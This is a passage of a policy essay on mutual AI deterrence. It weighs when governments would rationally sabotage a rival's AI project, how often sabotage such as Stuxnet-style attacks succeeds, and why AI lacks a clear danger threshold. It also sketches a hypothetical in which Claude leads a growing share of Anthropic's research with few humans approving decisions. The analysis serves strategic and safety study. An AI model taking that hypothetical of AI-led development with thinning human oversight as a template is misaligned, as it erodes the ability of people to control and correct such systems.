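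How sure should a government be before it acts? Let p be the probability that the rival's project is dangerous, M the cost of missing a dangerous project, and F the cost of attacking a harmless one. If an attack always works, the government should attack when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F ÷ (F + M).

If attacking a harmless project is as bad as missing a dangerous one, a government should attack only when the danger is more likely than not. If missing a dangerous project is nine times as bad, it should attack whenever the probability of danger is above 10 percent. Just above that threshold, about nine out of ten attacks would hit harmless projects. So a government that believes missing a dangerous project would mean permanent domination could act rationally even if most of its attacks hit harmless projects.

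The threshold for attacking is higher if sabotage often fails. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. It also reports that in war games, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed progress without stopping it. If an attack has a 30 percent chance of preventing the danger, and a miss is still nine times as bad as a false alarm, the government should wait until p exceeds 27 percent. The formula leaves out retaliation for a justified attack, which would raise the threshold further.

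The harm from a false alarm depends on how far a state escalates in response. Secretly corrupting one training run might set the victim back a few weeks, since developers keep saved copies and can restart from one. Bombing a data center could start a war between nuclear powers. Even a cyberattack is risky. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a 2018 US policy document suggested the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging one with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja's escalation ladder would therefore make early mistakes less harmful, as long as the victim also regards the first step as minor.

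Governments may also overcorrect after a mistake, as US analysts did with Iraq in 2002. An agency that missed a major AI advance might treat the next large chip order as proof of a secret project.

### There is no bomb's worth of AI

Nuclear analysts watch for a few agreed thresholds, such as a test explosion or one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium. They can still be surprised, as they were by India's nuclear tests in 1998, and they can infer little from these thresholds about what a government intends. But the thresholds give analysts something definite to measure, and a government can use them to explain why it considers one enrichment plant more alarming than another.

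AI has no such line. Delaney argues that the gap between two countries' capabilities is what matters, so reaching superintelligence a week earlier would not automatically bring supremacy. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues likewise see "no obvious threshold" at which to attack. They fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which both sides watch each other with near-paranoid intensity.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at a huge fleet of AI systems building the next generation without people. This is sensible because such a fleet could turn a small lead into a large one, but it is hard to tell when a developer has crossed the line. Suppose the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads rises from 26 percent in August to 50, then 80, then 95, with a few people still approving the main decisions. Each step would look much like the one before, especially from outside.

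This makes a miss more likely, because no single report would justify an alarm. Wildeford and Delaney call it a "salami slicing problem", after the practice of taking something one thin slice at a time. It also makes a false alarm more likely, because a frightened government could treat any of these steps as the last one before superintelligence. Two analysts could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the rival had crossed the line, as US agencies did about the purpose of Iraq's aluminum tubes. The rival also wouldn't know which step to avoid.

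Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can work without a precise line. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid. Delaney adds that NATO countries deter Russian aircraft without saying exactly when they would shoot one down. But a blackout is obvious and radar can locate an aircraft, whereas a state using MAIM would have to act on private evidence about an unfinished project. Ambiguity may make the rival more cautious, but it doesn't help the state's own analysts decide whether the danger is real.

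MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating enough of them to train a frontier model. Satellites and sales records are good at detecting that kind of activity. A large undeclared cluster would be a violation whatever its owner was doing with it, so analysts would no longer have to guess what a model could do. But everyone, including states that never meant to seek dominance, would give up some of the benefits of advanced AI. Governments would also have to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improved.

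Another approach is to limit the damage if a warning comes late. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to discourage AI-fueled conflict. Mazarr would add a public promise by both countries not to attack each other's AI projects, along with better protection for infrastructure and enough investment to keep up. A government that expected to survive a surprise would have less reason to attack on weak evidence.

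Mazarr's plan also contains a conflict. He wants the United States to learn as much as possible about China's AI programs while hiding and dispersing parts of its own to protect them from attack. If China did the same, both countries would be safer from sabotage but would know less about what the other was building.
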